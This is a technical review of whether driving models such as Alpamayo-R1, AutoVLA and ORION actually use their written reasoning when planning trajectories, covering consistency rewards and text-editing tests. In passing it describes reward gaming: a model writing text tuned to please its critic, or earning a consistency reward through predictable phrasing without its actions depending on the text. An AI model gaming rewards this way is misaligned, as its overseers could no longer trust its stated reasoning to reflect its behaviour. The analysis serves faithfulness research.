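*Alpamayo-R1* tests whether reasoning improves planning by fine-tuning models on the same Chain of Causation clips with different outputs. Some models produced only a trajectory, some wrote meta-actions first, and some wrote the full reasoning first. The figures are from the paper's first version and give the average displacement error over six seconds, in metres, for the best of six sampled trajectories.

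| Model size, test cases, route given | Trajectory only | Meta-actions first | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, ordinary, no | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| 3 billion, ordinary, no | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| 0.5 billion, ordinary, yes | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| 0.5 billion, challenging, yes | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

The headline improvement of "up to 12%", in the last row, comes from a model about a twentieth the size of the released one. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for the successor, Alpamayo 1.5, lists the same two error figures, with a note to update them once there is a 10-billion-parameter model. On ordinary cases, the gain ranges from 1.6% to 7%.

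The model achieved about half of the gain on challenging cases when it wrote only meta-actions. Similarly, in EMMA's results, the meta-decision helped more than any other single part of the text. The improvement was also smaller over the first three seconds, at 8%. Both results fit the idea that the stated decision guided the trajectory. The early improvement would be smaller because past motion constrains the near future more tightly than the far future.

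Alpamayo-R1's gain, like EMMA's, could come from extra supervision. It could also come from extra computation. All the models compared had the same clips, but the paper doesn't include a model that wrote filler text instead of reasons, or one that learned from the reasoning but drove without writing it.

Taking the best of six trajectories complicates matters further. If the model writes "yield" in three samples and "continue" in three, one of the six will probably be close to what the driver did, whichever it was. The score could improve because the text makes the samples more varied, although the car can follow only one of them. (The trajectory-only baseline gets some variety from its starting noise.)

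### Fewer close encounters in simulation

The closed-loop tests used AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, which rebuilds recorded drives so that the camera images change when the car leaves its original path. Other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the car.

In the first version, the trajectory-only model left the road in 17% of 75 difficult scenarios and the reasoning model in 11%, with stated uncertainties of 3 and 2 percentage points. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, with the same uncertainties. That is a drop from three scenarios to about two, so the original claim of a 25% reduction rested on roughly one scenario. In the January abstract, Wang and colleagues changed the figure to 35% without giving the underlying rates. *Training Cars to Reason*, an outside summary from DeepLearning.AI, notes that NVIDIA does not specify how near another vehicle must be to count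 as a close encounter.

The model card reports that the released model drove an average of 0.73 km between such events on a much larger set of 910 scenarios. The card lists no version without reasoning, so the figure cannot show what the reasoning contributed.

Like the table above, the closed-loop comparison is between separately trained models, so it is also weak evidence about whether the written reasoning affects the trajectory. NVIDIA also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention. This shows that the system is fast and capable enough to do so, but not whether the car would have driven differently with other words in the cache.

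### The 132.8% improvement in the labels

NVIDIA also reports that its structured labels improved a "causal relationship score" by 132.8% over free-form reasoning. The score evaluates the training text and involves no driving model. GPT-5 answered true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, covering the driving decision, whether causes were present, and whether they explained the decision. Its answers matched human answers 92% of the time.

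A 132.8% increase means the score is 2.33 times as high, so if the maximum is 100%, the free-form text scored at most 43%. Some of the difference arises because the questions ask for a decision and its causes, which the structured format requires and free-form text may leave out. GPT-5 also wrote some of the automatic labels.

The "causal relationship" in this score is the link a reader would see between the scene and the human driver's decision, so the score measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Better labels may well teach a model to write more accurate reasons, and clearer decision words are easier for an action expert to use. But a dataset with a perfect score could still produce an action expert whose trajectories don't depend on the text.

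### What NVIDIA claims for the design

The first version of the *Alpamayo-R1* paper argues that stated decisions should "directly condition or control low-level trajectory generation". It presents reasoning as a functional component of the system, not just an aid to interpretation. It also expects the text to allow safety checks while the car is driving.

"Condition" describes the architecture correctly, since the reasoning is part of the expert's input. "Control" is a stronger claim, because it requires the trajectory to change when the decision does. The comparisons with the baseline support the view that reasoning is functional in Foutter and colleagues' sense, at least for the small models tested. They don't show whether the text has to be present during driving. A runtime safety check depends on this, because a monitor that predicts from the word "yield" that the car will slow down is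 reliable only if the expert's trajectory follows the text.

The Alpamayo-R1 paper acknowledges that imitation training on reasoning and trajectories together does not explicitly enforce agreement between the two, so the trained model's reasoning may contradict its trajectory. RL post-training therefore rewards agreement.

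## Alpamayo-R1: rewarding agreement between reasoning and action

A model trained only by imitation isn't trained to act on its own reasoning. During supervised fine-tuning, Alpamayo-R1 predicts each token from the recorded tokens before it (teacher forcing), so the text before each training trajectory comes from the dataset and usually fits what the driver did. On the road, the model continues from its own text, which may be wrong. Wang and colleagues added RL post-training partly because it samples the model's own text and trajectory and scores them together.

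They list other weaknesses of imitation. The automatic labels contain errors that the model may copy. The model may also memorise common patterns of reasoning without learning when they apply, and it may cite causes that are not in the scene, because predicting the next token doesn't involve checking the text against the images.

In one Alpamayo-R1 example, the fine-tuned model's text at a stop sign correctly describes the car slowing down, stopping and then accelerating, but its trajectory stops halfway and never moves off. In another, the text describes the car following a lead vehicle in its lane, but the trajectory changes lanes. After RL, the trajectory matches the text in both cases.

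### Three rewards

The first reward is a score from 0 to 5 that a large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Cosmos-Reason, gives to the reasoning Alpamayo-R1 wrote. This critic also receives the latest camera images and the reference reasoning from the dataset. A 5 means the behaviour and its causes fully match the reference, a 3 means the behaviour is roughly right but the reasons are incomplete, and a 1 means the behaviour is wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that such models can judge driving explanations reliably even if they are poor at writing them.

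The reference describes what one driver did. In the parked van example from the first section, a model that writes "nudge right" may score only 1, even though the decision is sensible, because the recorded driver went left.

The second reward, for reasoning-action consistency, compares the text with the model's own trajectory. It uses neither the images nor the human driver's path.

The third scores the trajectory:

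$$r_{\text{traj}} = \lambda_{\text{L2}}\lVert x_{\text{pred}} - x_{\text{expert}}\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{coll}}\,\mathbb{I}[\text{collision}] + \lambda_{\text{jerk}}\,J(x_{\text{pred}})$$

The terms measure the distance from the human driver's path, whether the car hits anything, and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). All three grow as the driving gets worse, so the weights $\lambda$ have to be negative for the reward to favor better driving.

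The paper gives no values for these weights or for the balance between the three rewards. The balance matters because the critic's score can reach 5, while the consistency reward can reach only 1. If training simply added the rewards, improving the text by one grade would raise the total as much as removing a contradiction between the text and the trajectory.

### The consistency rule

To score a sample, the system first converts the predicted trajectory into meta-actions on two axes. Along the road, the car can accelerate or decelerate (gently or strongly), maintain its speed, stop or reverse. Sideways, it can steer left or right (normally or sharply), go straight, or reverse to either side. A lane change to the left might become "steer left", then a brief "steer right" to straighten the car, then "go straight".

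The system then parses the text to find the intended behaviour, which has to correspond to a decision from the closed list that the annotators used. Finally, a set of rules compares the intended behaviour with the meta-actions:

$$r_{\text{consistency}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the text states a recognised decision and both axes match} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model generates the reasoning "yield to the black SUV and keep to the lane". A trajectory that slows down and goes straight gets a reward of 1. One that slows down but drifts into the next lane gets 0, as does one that accelerates through the junction. If the reasoning is "be careful at the junction", every trajectory gets 0 because the text contains no recognised decision. The paper does not give the matching rules, so it is unclear how much a car has to slow down to count as yielding.

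The rule checks the decision but not the reason for it. "Yield to the black SUV" and "yield to the cyclist" earn the same reward for the same braking, even if there is no cyclist. Only the critic's grade penalises a false reason.

### What each reward changed

Wang and colleagues tested the rewards on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. For each scene, they sampled six outputs and evaluated the most likely one.

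| Training | ADE | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

NVIDIA's headline gains of 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in consistency come from the third row. These are relative gains, and consistency rose by 23 percentage points. With the safety reward added, the gains are 42% and 34%, and 17% of outputs still fail the consistency rule. The 45% gain was measured with the same kind of grade that training rewarded, so the model may partly have learned to write reasoning that the critic grades highly.

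When training rewarded only the reasoning, the reasoning grade rose by 1.4 points, but consistency between the reasoning and the actions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, and the trajectories moved slightly further from the human driver's. The text matched the driver's decision more often, so trajectories that reliably followed the text should have done so too. This suggests that, before training rewarded consistency, the model's trajectories depended only loosely on its text.

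Another possible explanation for the drop is that the model's text became more specific. The fine-tuned model tended to write bland text, such as "maintaining a consistent speed and lane position", which many trajectories satisfy. After training with the reasoning reward, it described actions such as waiting for pedestrians and then accelerating once they had cleared the path. Fewer trajectories match such a description, so the consistency score could fall even if the link between text and trajectory was as strong as before.

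Adding the consistency reward raised agreement from 0.53 to 0.85. The reasoning grade stayed at 4.5, while the average error fell by 12%, from 2.19 to 1.92 m. The reward therefore probably changed mostly the trajectories, bringing them closer to the human driver's path and to the text that described it. The model may have learned to use its text, or it may have learned to plan better from the images.

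The paper doesn't include a version trained with only the consistency reward, which would show whether a model can earn the reward through shortcuts such as writing "keep speed, keep lane" more often. The ablation also has no error bars, so differences such as 0.85 against 0.83 may be noise.

### Which trajectory the score describes

The action expert drives the car, but the RL stage almost certainly scored the language model's token trajectory instead. GRPO needs the probability of each sampled output, which can be computed directly for a language model by multiplying its token probabilities, but not for a flow-matching network like the action expert. Wang and colleagues give easier RL as one reason for using discrete tokens.

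The paper does not state whether the ablation measured the token trajectories or the expert's. Picking the most likely of six outputs is again easy with tokens and awkward with the expert, so the 0.85 probably describes the token trajectories. The paper therefore does not show how often the trajectory that drives the car agrees with the text.

That rate could well be lower. RL changes the language model's weights, and therefore the keys and values that the expert reads, but the paper mentions no further training of the expert during the RL stage. The expert was trained by imitation, and the consistency reward may never have penalised it for contradicting the text. But RL might also make the stored keys and values for "yield" a clearer signal for braking, so the expert could follow the text more closely without further training.

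NVIDIA has continued to use RL on larger models. Its catalogue entry for Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, describes the model as RL post-trained. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* also describes Alpamayo 2 Super as RL post-trained. Alpamayo 2 Super has a 32-billion-parameter language model and can output meta-actions. But RL post-training does not have to include a reward for agreement. NVIDIA's guide to training Alpamayo models in simulation lists progress and lane keeping among the common reward terms for improving trajectories.

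### One update with four samples

GRPO compares several outputs for the same scene. Wang and colleagues subtract the group's average reward from each reward to get an advantage $A_i$, and turn the advantages into weights $w_i$:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(\beta A_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta A_j)}$$

Training then raises the log-probability of each output in proportion to its weight. A penalty helps keep the model close to the fine-tuned version.

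Suppose four outputs earn consistency rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The usual form of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.5, which would give +1, +1, −1 and −1. With $\beta = 1$, chosen for illustration, the undivided advantages give weights of 0.37, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.13. Equal weights of 0.25 would on average leave the model unchanged, so this update makes the first two outputs more likely and the other two less likely.

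The same four rewards can come from quite different groups. In each row below, a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing.

| What varies | Outputs that earn 1 | Outputs that earn 0 | Main effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and action | "slow", brakes; "keep speed", keeps speed | "slow", keeps speed; "keep speed", brakes | The action matches the text more often |
| Text only | "slow", brakes (twice) | "keep speed", brakes (twice) | The model writes "slow" more often |
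| Action only | "slow", brakes (twice) | "slow", keeps speed (twice) | The car brakes more often |

In the first group, "slow" appears once with a reward and once without, so the update has no net effect on its probability. The same is true of braking. The reward depends only on how text and action are paired, so the model can improve only by making the action depend on the text.

In the second group, the car brakes regardless of the text. The model never sampled an output in which it wrote "keep speed" and kept its speed, so the update cannot reinforce that combination. It can much more easily lower the probability of writing "keep speed". In general, the update mostly changes whichever is less certain, the text or the action, because the gradient for a choice the model makes almost every time is close to zero.

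In the third group, the pedestrian and the word "slow" are both present in all four outputs, so the network can learn to brake for either one and get the same reward. The action may therefore not be learning to follow the text, even though it looks that way.

The other two rewards can also make the text and trajectory agree, because the model can infer each from the scene. The critic encourages text closer to the reference, and the trajectory reward encourages a path closer to the human driver's. Since the reference describes that driver's decision, a model that gets both right will have consistent outputs even if its trajectory doesn't depend on its text.

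The actions of models A and B from the opening example always match their text, because A reacts to the pedestrian and B reacts to the word. Every output therefore gets a consistency reward of 1, so all the advantages are zero and the reward has no further effect on either model.

### When ignoring the text costs reward

The reward can favour a model like B if the text varies between samples. Suppose that, with a pedestrian at the crossing, a model writes "slow" with probability $p$ and "keep speed" otherwise. If the car brakes with probability $q$ regardless of the text, the two agree with probability

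$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) \le \max(p,\, 1-p)$$

An action that follows the text always agrees with it, so ignoring the text lowers expected reward by at least $\min(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model writes "slow". If $p$ is 0.9, the best action that ignores the text has an expected reward of 0.9, compared with 1 for an action that follows it. The sampler picks the words at random, so the scene alone can't predict which ones will appear, and the action can match them consistently only by using them. This is the strongest argument that a consistency reward can produce causal dependence on the text.

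The pressure disappears as the text becomes predictable. When the model writes "slow" 90% of the time and always brakes, 34% of groups of four contain a contradiction the update can use. At 99%, only 4% do. Training can reach 99% simply by making "slow" more likely. The penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model counters this by preserving some of the original variety in the text. The choice of scenes for RL also counters it. Wang and colleagues selected about half of them because the model's preferences among its outputs conflicted with the rewards.

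Following the text can also be dangerous. In the 90% example, a model that always follows it will drive past the pedestrian at full speed one time in ten and still receive the full consistency reward. The trajectory reward penalises this, and if the penalty is large enough, the model will learn to ignore its text when the text is dangerous. The ablation may show a slight effect of this conflict, since adding the safety reward reduced close encounters from 6.2% to 3.7% but also lowered consistency by 0.02.

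Sampling repeatedly from the same scene also provides a small randomised experiment. The scene sets the odds of "slow" and "keep speed", but a random number generator picks between them. If the car repeatedly brakes after "slow" and keeps its speed after "keep speed", the text must be making the difference. Unlike agreement across different scenes, agreement across many samples from one scene can therefore be evidence that the action depends causally on the text. RL training generates many such samples, but the ablation reports only the most likely output for each scene. Testing the effect of text that the model would never write for the scene still requires editing the reasoning.

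### What other rewards compare

*WorkDrive* (2026) trains a driving model for roadworks with a narrower version of the consistency reward. The model writes its reasons, then a meta-action, then a trajectory. The reward compares the sideways direction in the meta-action with the average curvature of the trajectory, and is zero if the three parts are missing or out of order. Agreement rose from 80.2% to 100%.

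The reward doesn't depend on the stated reasons, and the model could reach 100% agreement by learning to predict which way its own trajectory will bend. The trajectories did change, however. The collision rate fell from 11.49% to 7.03%, and the final displacement error fell from 38.35 to 35.87. Average error rose slightly over the two shorter horizons and fell over the longest. The reward includes neither collisions nor the human driver's path, so agreement seems to have helped the planning in some way, but these figures don't establish whether the trajectory now uses the meta-action.

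*DriveMA* (2026) replaces long explanations with meta-actions, which it calls verifiable because a rule can derive them from any trajectory. The same kind of rule labels human drives for training and checks whether the model's own trajectories match its stated decisions. The paper's conclusion reports better agreement between decisions and trajectories, as well as better trajectories. A meta-action doesn't give a reason, so it can't give a false one, but it also doesn't explain why the car braked.

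Alpamayo-R1 gives one reward to the text and trajectory together, while DriveMA's RL assigns credit separately to each turn of the model's output. Separate credit could remove one of the easy ways to reach agreement described above. If only the trajectory received credit for agreement, the reward itself would not encourage the model to change its decision to suit an action it was going to take anyway, though the model could still base both the decision and the action on the scene.

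According to *Drive the Thoughts*, the validator in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang et al., 2026) checks structured fields in the reasoning against the final meta-action, which is also text. This can catch a decision to accelerate after the reasoning lists a red light, but it can't catch a trajectory that contradicts the decision, because the validator doesn't check the trajectory.

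The same planner illustrates how reasoning can make driving worse even when the action is consistent with it. The planner writes full reasoning only for scenes that it classifies as complex. Its decisions were correct 80.14% of the time with this approach, and 77.87% when it wrote full reasoning for every scene. In one example, the full reasoning contained a hallucinated risk and led to a needlessly cautious manoeuvre, which a consistency reward would not have penalised because the text and the action agreed.

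The order in which a model generates its reasoning and action limits what all of these rewards can do. *AUGUstus* (2026) describes a model that can generate its action before its reasoning to save time, and trains both with GRPO. It reports that rewarding reasoning that supports planning improved the driving. In that order, as with OmniDrive, the text comes too late to affect the action, so any improvement must come through the shared weights. A reward for agreement could make the text describe the driving more accurately, but the text still would not influence the action.

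*Drive the Thoughts* objects that systems trained with such rewards mostly use reasoning to improve trajectories and do not verify its reliability while the car is driving. A consistency check could also run in the car, since it needs only the text and the planned trajectory. It would catch contradictions between them, but Model A and Model B would both pass.

A reward can distinguish those two models if it uses text that the model did not write for the scene. Foutter and colleagues tested one such reward, called ADE-Swap. It compares the probability of the model's trajectory given the model's own reasoning with its probability given stored reasoning that implies a different manoeuvre. Model A would receive no reward, because its trajectory is equally probable given either text. Model B would receive the reward in every scene, even when the word it follows is wrong.

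## AutoVLA, ORION and Alpamayo: editing the reasoning and measuring the trajectory

Swapping the reasoning, as ADE-Swap does in training, can also test a finished model. Manalu and colleagues, at KAIST in South Korea, ran this test on four released models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. They edited each model's reasoning and measured how far the new trajectory was from the one generated with the original text. All four are reason-then-act models, but they connect the text to the trajectory in different ways.

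### How the text reaches the trajectory in each model

Of the three models, AutoVLA connects reasoning to actions most directly. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adds 2,048 action tokens to the vocabulary of a 3-billion-parameter language model. Each token represents a change in position and heading over half a second. The model writes its reasoning first, then ten action tokens that form a five-second path, so replacing "turn left" in the reasoning changes the input used to generate all ten.

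AutoVLA's input also includes a navigation instruction, such as "Turn Left". A larger model, given the driver's actual manoeuvre as a hint, wrote the reasoning used to train AutoVLA. Zhou and colleagues also trained AutoVLA to drive without reasoning, using a short fixed phrase in its place.

ORION has a single token between the language and the path. Its language model answers questions about the scene, the important objects and the right action, and then produces a special planning token $s$. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ORION*, describe the two steps as

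$$s \sim p(s \mid x_s, x_h, x_q, x_a), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid s)$$

where $x_s$ and $x_h$ represent the present and past scene, $x_q$ is the question and $x_a$ is the model's written answer. The planner receives the list of numbers that the language model computes for $s$, and no words. *Orion-Lite* (2026) argues that the language model in such a design is in effect an oversized feature extractor, because the trajectory comes from its internal state rather than its text. However, the model computes that state after it has written its answers, so the state can still carry their meaning.

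Two features of ORION make it plausible that the generated text only weakly influences the trajectory. In the second of its three training stages, the model learned to plan without any question-and-answer text. The planner also outputs six trajectories, one for each navigation command, so the command can determine the direction without the text.

According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert in the Alpamayo models attends at every layer to the language model's stored keys and values. Editing the reasoning text leaves the stored entries for the images intact.

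### Five edits and a paraphrase

Manalu and colleagues altered the reasoning in five ways.

| Edit | What takes the place of the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | An empty string |
| Filler | Meaningless tokens of the same length | Full stops and line breaks |
| Mistake | A language model's rewrite of the decision | "Nudge right" becomes "nudge left", and the truck in the text changes sides |
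| Negate | A fixed template that denies the decision | "Stop to yield" becomes "no need to stop" |
| Swap | A decision from another scene | "Slow down" for speed bumps becomes "accelerate" behind another car |

Delete and Filler remove the words, while Mistake, Negate and Swap insert a different decision. A second language model classified each decision by speed and direction to check that the rewrites had changed it.

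As a control, the researchers also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

$$\Delta = \mathcal{D}(a_{\text{edit}}, a_{\text{own}}) - \mathcal{D}(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{own}})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the ADE or FDE between two trajectories from the same model. Suppose a Mistake edit moves Alpamayo-1.5's path by 0.94 m on average, and a paraphrase moves it by 0.30 m. The effect of the changed meaning is then 0.64 m. To compare models, Manalu and colleagues divide this by the distance the path moves when the camera images are blank, which is 3.28 m for Alpamayo-1.5. The result is 19.5%. (The 0.94 and 0.30 m are invented for illustration, but 0.64 m is the average effect they measured.)

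They ran every test with three random seeds and compared only trajectories with the same seed, so different starting noise cannot explain the movement. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, which adds language annotations to nuScenes, and 349 events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) lists 349 reasoning labels on 290 clips in that dataset's validation set. These are probably the same events. If so, some share a clip and are not independent.

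ADE and FDE measure how far the path moves but not in which direction. If the edited text reads "nudge left", a path that moves a metre to the right scores the same as one that moves a metre to the left. The percentages can also make the text's effect look small, because they compare it with the effect of blanking the cameras, which is an extreme change. Even if the model follows the new text perfectly, changing a half-metre nudge to the right into one to the left moves the car at most a metre, or about 30% of the effect of blanking Alpamayo-1.5's cameras.

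### Missing words and changed meanings

The table gives each effect on ADE as a percentage of the same model's camera effect, calculated from the distances that Manalu and colleagues report.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
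| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text had an average effect of 15.65%, compared with 3.26% for changing its meaning. ORION's negative value means that reversing the decision moved its path slightly less than a paraphrase did. Manalu and colleagues conclude that, for these two models, the presence of text matters more than its meaning.

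The gap is real, but it has another possible explanation. AutoVLA was trained on two formats, full reasoning and the short fixed phrase. An empty string or a row of full stops matches neither, so the path may move because the input is unfamiliar. The edits also differ in how much of the reasoning they change. In AutoVLA, the edits that changed the meaning affected only the passage that justifies the action, so the descriptions of the scene and its objects could still support the original plan. In ORION, they affected the justification that follows the recommended action. If the recommendation stayed in place, the planning token could still draw on the original decision.

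The 3.26% average is also much lower than AutoVLA's response to Mistake, which was 8.3% on one dataset and 10.1% on the other. That is about half of Alpamayo-1.5's response to the same edit. AutoVLA's path therefore depends somewhat on the stated decision, but a model that reliably followed its decision should have responded to Swap and Negate as well.

Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to all three changes of meaning, by 14.48% to 19.46%, and the end of its path moved 1.6 to 2.1 m further than it did with a paraphrase. An average of 2.1 m could come from small shifts in every scene or large ones in a few. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes evenly to a stop over the 6.4 seconds Alpamayo plans ends up 32 m short of where it would have been at constant speed. One such change in 15 scenes, with no effect in the other 14, would produce that average. Manalu and colleagues report means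 rather than the share of scenes in which the manoeuvre changed, which would distinguish these cases.

Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text moved its path only 0.005 m further than paraphrasing it did, so the action expert apparently produces much the same path with or without the model's own reasoning. This fits the argument in the first section that text a model writes for itself adds no information about the scene. The images and past motion already lead to the manoeuvre, and the text matters only when someone changes it to contradict them. If Alpamayo-1.5 writes "slow for the pedestrian" and brakes, it would probably have braked without the sentence, though the opposite sentence might have weakened the braking.

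Alpamayo-R1's results are less regular. Mistake edits moved its path by 14.9% of the camera effect, but Swap and Negate edits moved it by only 2.2% and 3.1%. The model may follow a new decision only when the stated reason roughly fits the images. A Mistake edit can keep the truck that is in the scene and reverse the nudge, while a Swap edit uses a sentence from another scene, which may mention a car that isn't there. The Mistake edits might also have required larger speed changes than the other edits.

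### ORION with its words in random order

ORION may have responded weakly because it was tested on images of real streets after training on simulated ones. Fu and colleagues developed the model mainly on images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and used a modified version for their own nuScenes tests. Manalu and colleagues tested ORION on DriveLM, whose images come from nuScenes, but describe a model with the original temporal module, so they may have used the weights trained on the simulator.

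*VLADriveBench*, from Uber, tested ORION in CARLA and reached a similar conclusion. The researchers took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. The distance that ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds fell at 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.437 m. The same words in random order had almost the same effect, reducing the distance at 81.4% of steps, by 0.429 m, so the first result doesn't show that ORION was responding to the text's meaning. Repeating the word "depicts" reduced the distance by 0.846 m, almost twice as much as the original text. Of the texts that the researchers wrote themselves, only an instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual.

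A path can therefore change when the words change without depending on their meaning. Judged only by how often its text and action agreed, ORION looked better than either Alpamayo model in the same benchmark. At speeds of 2 to 4 m/s, the two agreed in 96.5% of the cases where the text called for acceleration.

Learning to write the text still seems to help ORION drive, so in Foutter and colleagues' terms its reasoning is functional, though not faithful. ORION completed 44.66% of the routes in a closed-loop benchmark when trained on planning alone, and 54.62% when also trained on questions and answers.

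### Removing the object that the reasoning names

Manalu and colleagues also changed the images without changing the text. They picked an object that a model had given as a reason for its manoeuvre, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from the camera frames along with its shadow and reflections. The model then wrote new reasoning and planned a new path. They built 157 such cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

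In the cases evaluated, the new reasoning never treated the missing object as still present. The models' text therefore tracks what the cameras show, at least for objects the models had mentioned. Tests that edit the text cannot reveal this.

The paths did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left of the lane. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path hardly changed. Neither sentence explains that path well, since the first gives an unnecessary cause and the second gives the opposite direction. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

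The experiment kept the car's past motion the same. If the human driver had already begun to steer around the truck, the recorded motion would still contain the start of that manoeuvre after the truck was removed from the images. A model that continued the motion would keep its old path but could still write a reason that matched the new images. Similarly, the DriveMind planners followed their mirrored past motion while their text matched the camera images.

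### Agreement and dependence can come apart

The models rank differently when compared by how often their text and path agree. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model's unedited text committed to left or right and checked whether its unedited path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. Choosing a side by coin toss in 155 scenes would give 77.5 matches on average, with a standard deviation of 6.2, so the Alpamayo results are about what chance would produce.

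AutoVLA thus agrees with its text far more often than Alpamayo-1.5, although changing the meaning of the text affects it less. A simple model shows how this can happen. Let $y$ be how far to the left of the car's initial heading the path ends, and let $t$ be $+1$ if the text reads "left" and $-1$ if it reads "right". Then

$$y = b + e\,t$$

where $b$ is the part of the result that comes from everything except the text, and $e$ is the shift caused by the text. The path depends on the text whenever $e$ is not zero. The two agree whenever $y$ and $t$ have the same sign, and if $b$ is larger than $e$, this depends entirely on $b$.

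In AutoVLA, the navigation instruction could supply $b$. At a junction, "Turn Left" could lead the model both to write "left" and to plan a left turn, so text and path would agree even if $e$ were zero. The edits to the reasoning support this reading, because the path mostly stayed the same when the instruction was kept. The size of the manoeuvres also supports it. On DriveLM, the median paths for "left" and "right" end 7.06 m apart, roughly two lane widths, which suggests real turns or lane changes.

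Manalu and colleagues had to derive driving instructions for the PhysicalAI-AV scenes themselves, following AutoVLA's procedure for nuScenes. If that procedure uses the path the driver later took, the instruction reveals the driver's maneuver, and the predicted path could match the reasoning because both follow the instruction. Changing the instruction to "Turn Right" while keeping the reasoning at "turn left" would show which of the two the path follows. Counting matches between reasoning and path only in scenes where the instruction was to go straight would also help show this.

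For the Alpamayo models, $b$ could come from the shape of the road. Their stated directions include small nudges within a lane, and in 6.4 seconds at 10 m/s the car covers 64 m. On a gentle bend with a radius of 1 km, the road alone carries it sideways by

$$\frac{64^2}{2 \times 1000} \approx 2.0 \text{ m}$$

If the road bends to the right and the text moves the car half a metre to the left, the path might still end 1.5 m to the right of the car's initial heading. The test counts this as a contradiction, even though the path depends on the text as it should. Editing the text to "nudge right" would move the end of the path a metre further right, to 2.5 m.

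Road curvature cannot explain everything, though, because bends to the left and right should roughly cancel across many scenes. If the car held each half-metre nudge until the end of its path, the median endpoints for "left" and "right" should be about a metre apart, but for Alpamayo-1.5 they are 0.01 m apart. Either the car returns to the middle of the lane within the 6.4 seconds, as it would after passing a parked truck, or it often doesn't carry out the nudge.

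Measuring the car's position relative to the lane as it passes the obstacle would distinguish these possibilities. Measuring the sideways difference between two paths in the same scene, one after "nudge left" and one after "nudge right", would also work, because the bend in the road is the same for both. Such differences could be calculated from the trajectories that Manalu and colleagues' edits produced, but they report only unsigned distances.

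The 71 of 155 is therefore weak evidence that Alpamayo-1.5 contradicts its reasoning, and AutoVLA's 187 of 202 is weak evidence that it follows its own. For both models, the edits are better evidence of whether the trajectory depends on the reasoning, because they change the text without changing the road or the instruction.

### Whether reinforcement learning explains the difference

Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning, while Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to only one. Manalu and colleagues write that the two models "differ only in post-training", with R1 trained by imitation and 1.5 by imitation followed by RL. If that were so, the comparison would be a natural experiment on whether RL makes a driving model use its text.

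NVIDIA's description of Alpamayo-1.5 lists other differences from R1. Its language model is Cosmos-Reason2 instead of the earlier Cosmos-Reason, and it also accepts navigation guidance, different numbers of cameras and questions from users. Even without RL, a stronger language model might represent a decision such as "yield" more clearly in the state that the action expert reads.

The navigation guidance could matter even more. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) gives "turn left in 200m" as an example of a command that steers the trajectory. As with LINGO-2, a model trained to follow such commands may respond similarly to "left" in its own reasoning. Alpamayo-1.5's greater sensitivity could then come from learning to follow instructions, even if a reward for agreement contributed nothing.

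*VLADriveBench* also found that edits to the text had an effect three to five times weaker in R1 than in 1.5. The difference therefore appears in both real and simulated scenes, although another benchmark, CausalDriveBench, reports a contrary result for Alpamayo-1.5. *VLADriveBench* attributes the stronger effect to RL, but its description of the models also lists a stronger language model and more training data. The amount of data may not actually differ, since NVIDIA reports 80,000 hours of driving and 3 million reasoning examples for both models.

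If RL had taught Alpamayo-1.5 to match its text, its agreement rate should also have risen, but it was 46%, compared with 49% for R1. This is only weak evidence against that effect, because the side on which a path ends is a poor measure of a nudge. The consistency rule in the Alpamayo-R1 paper compares the text with steering along the path, so a brief nudge to the left could satisfy it even if the car then followed the road to the right.

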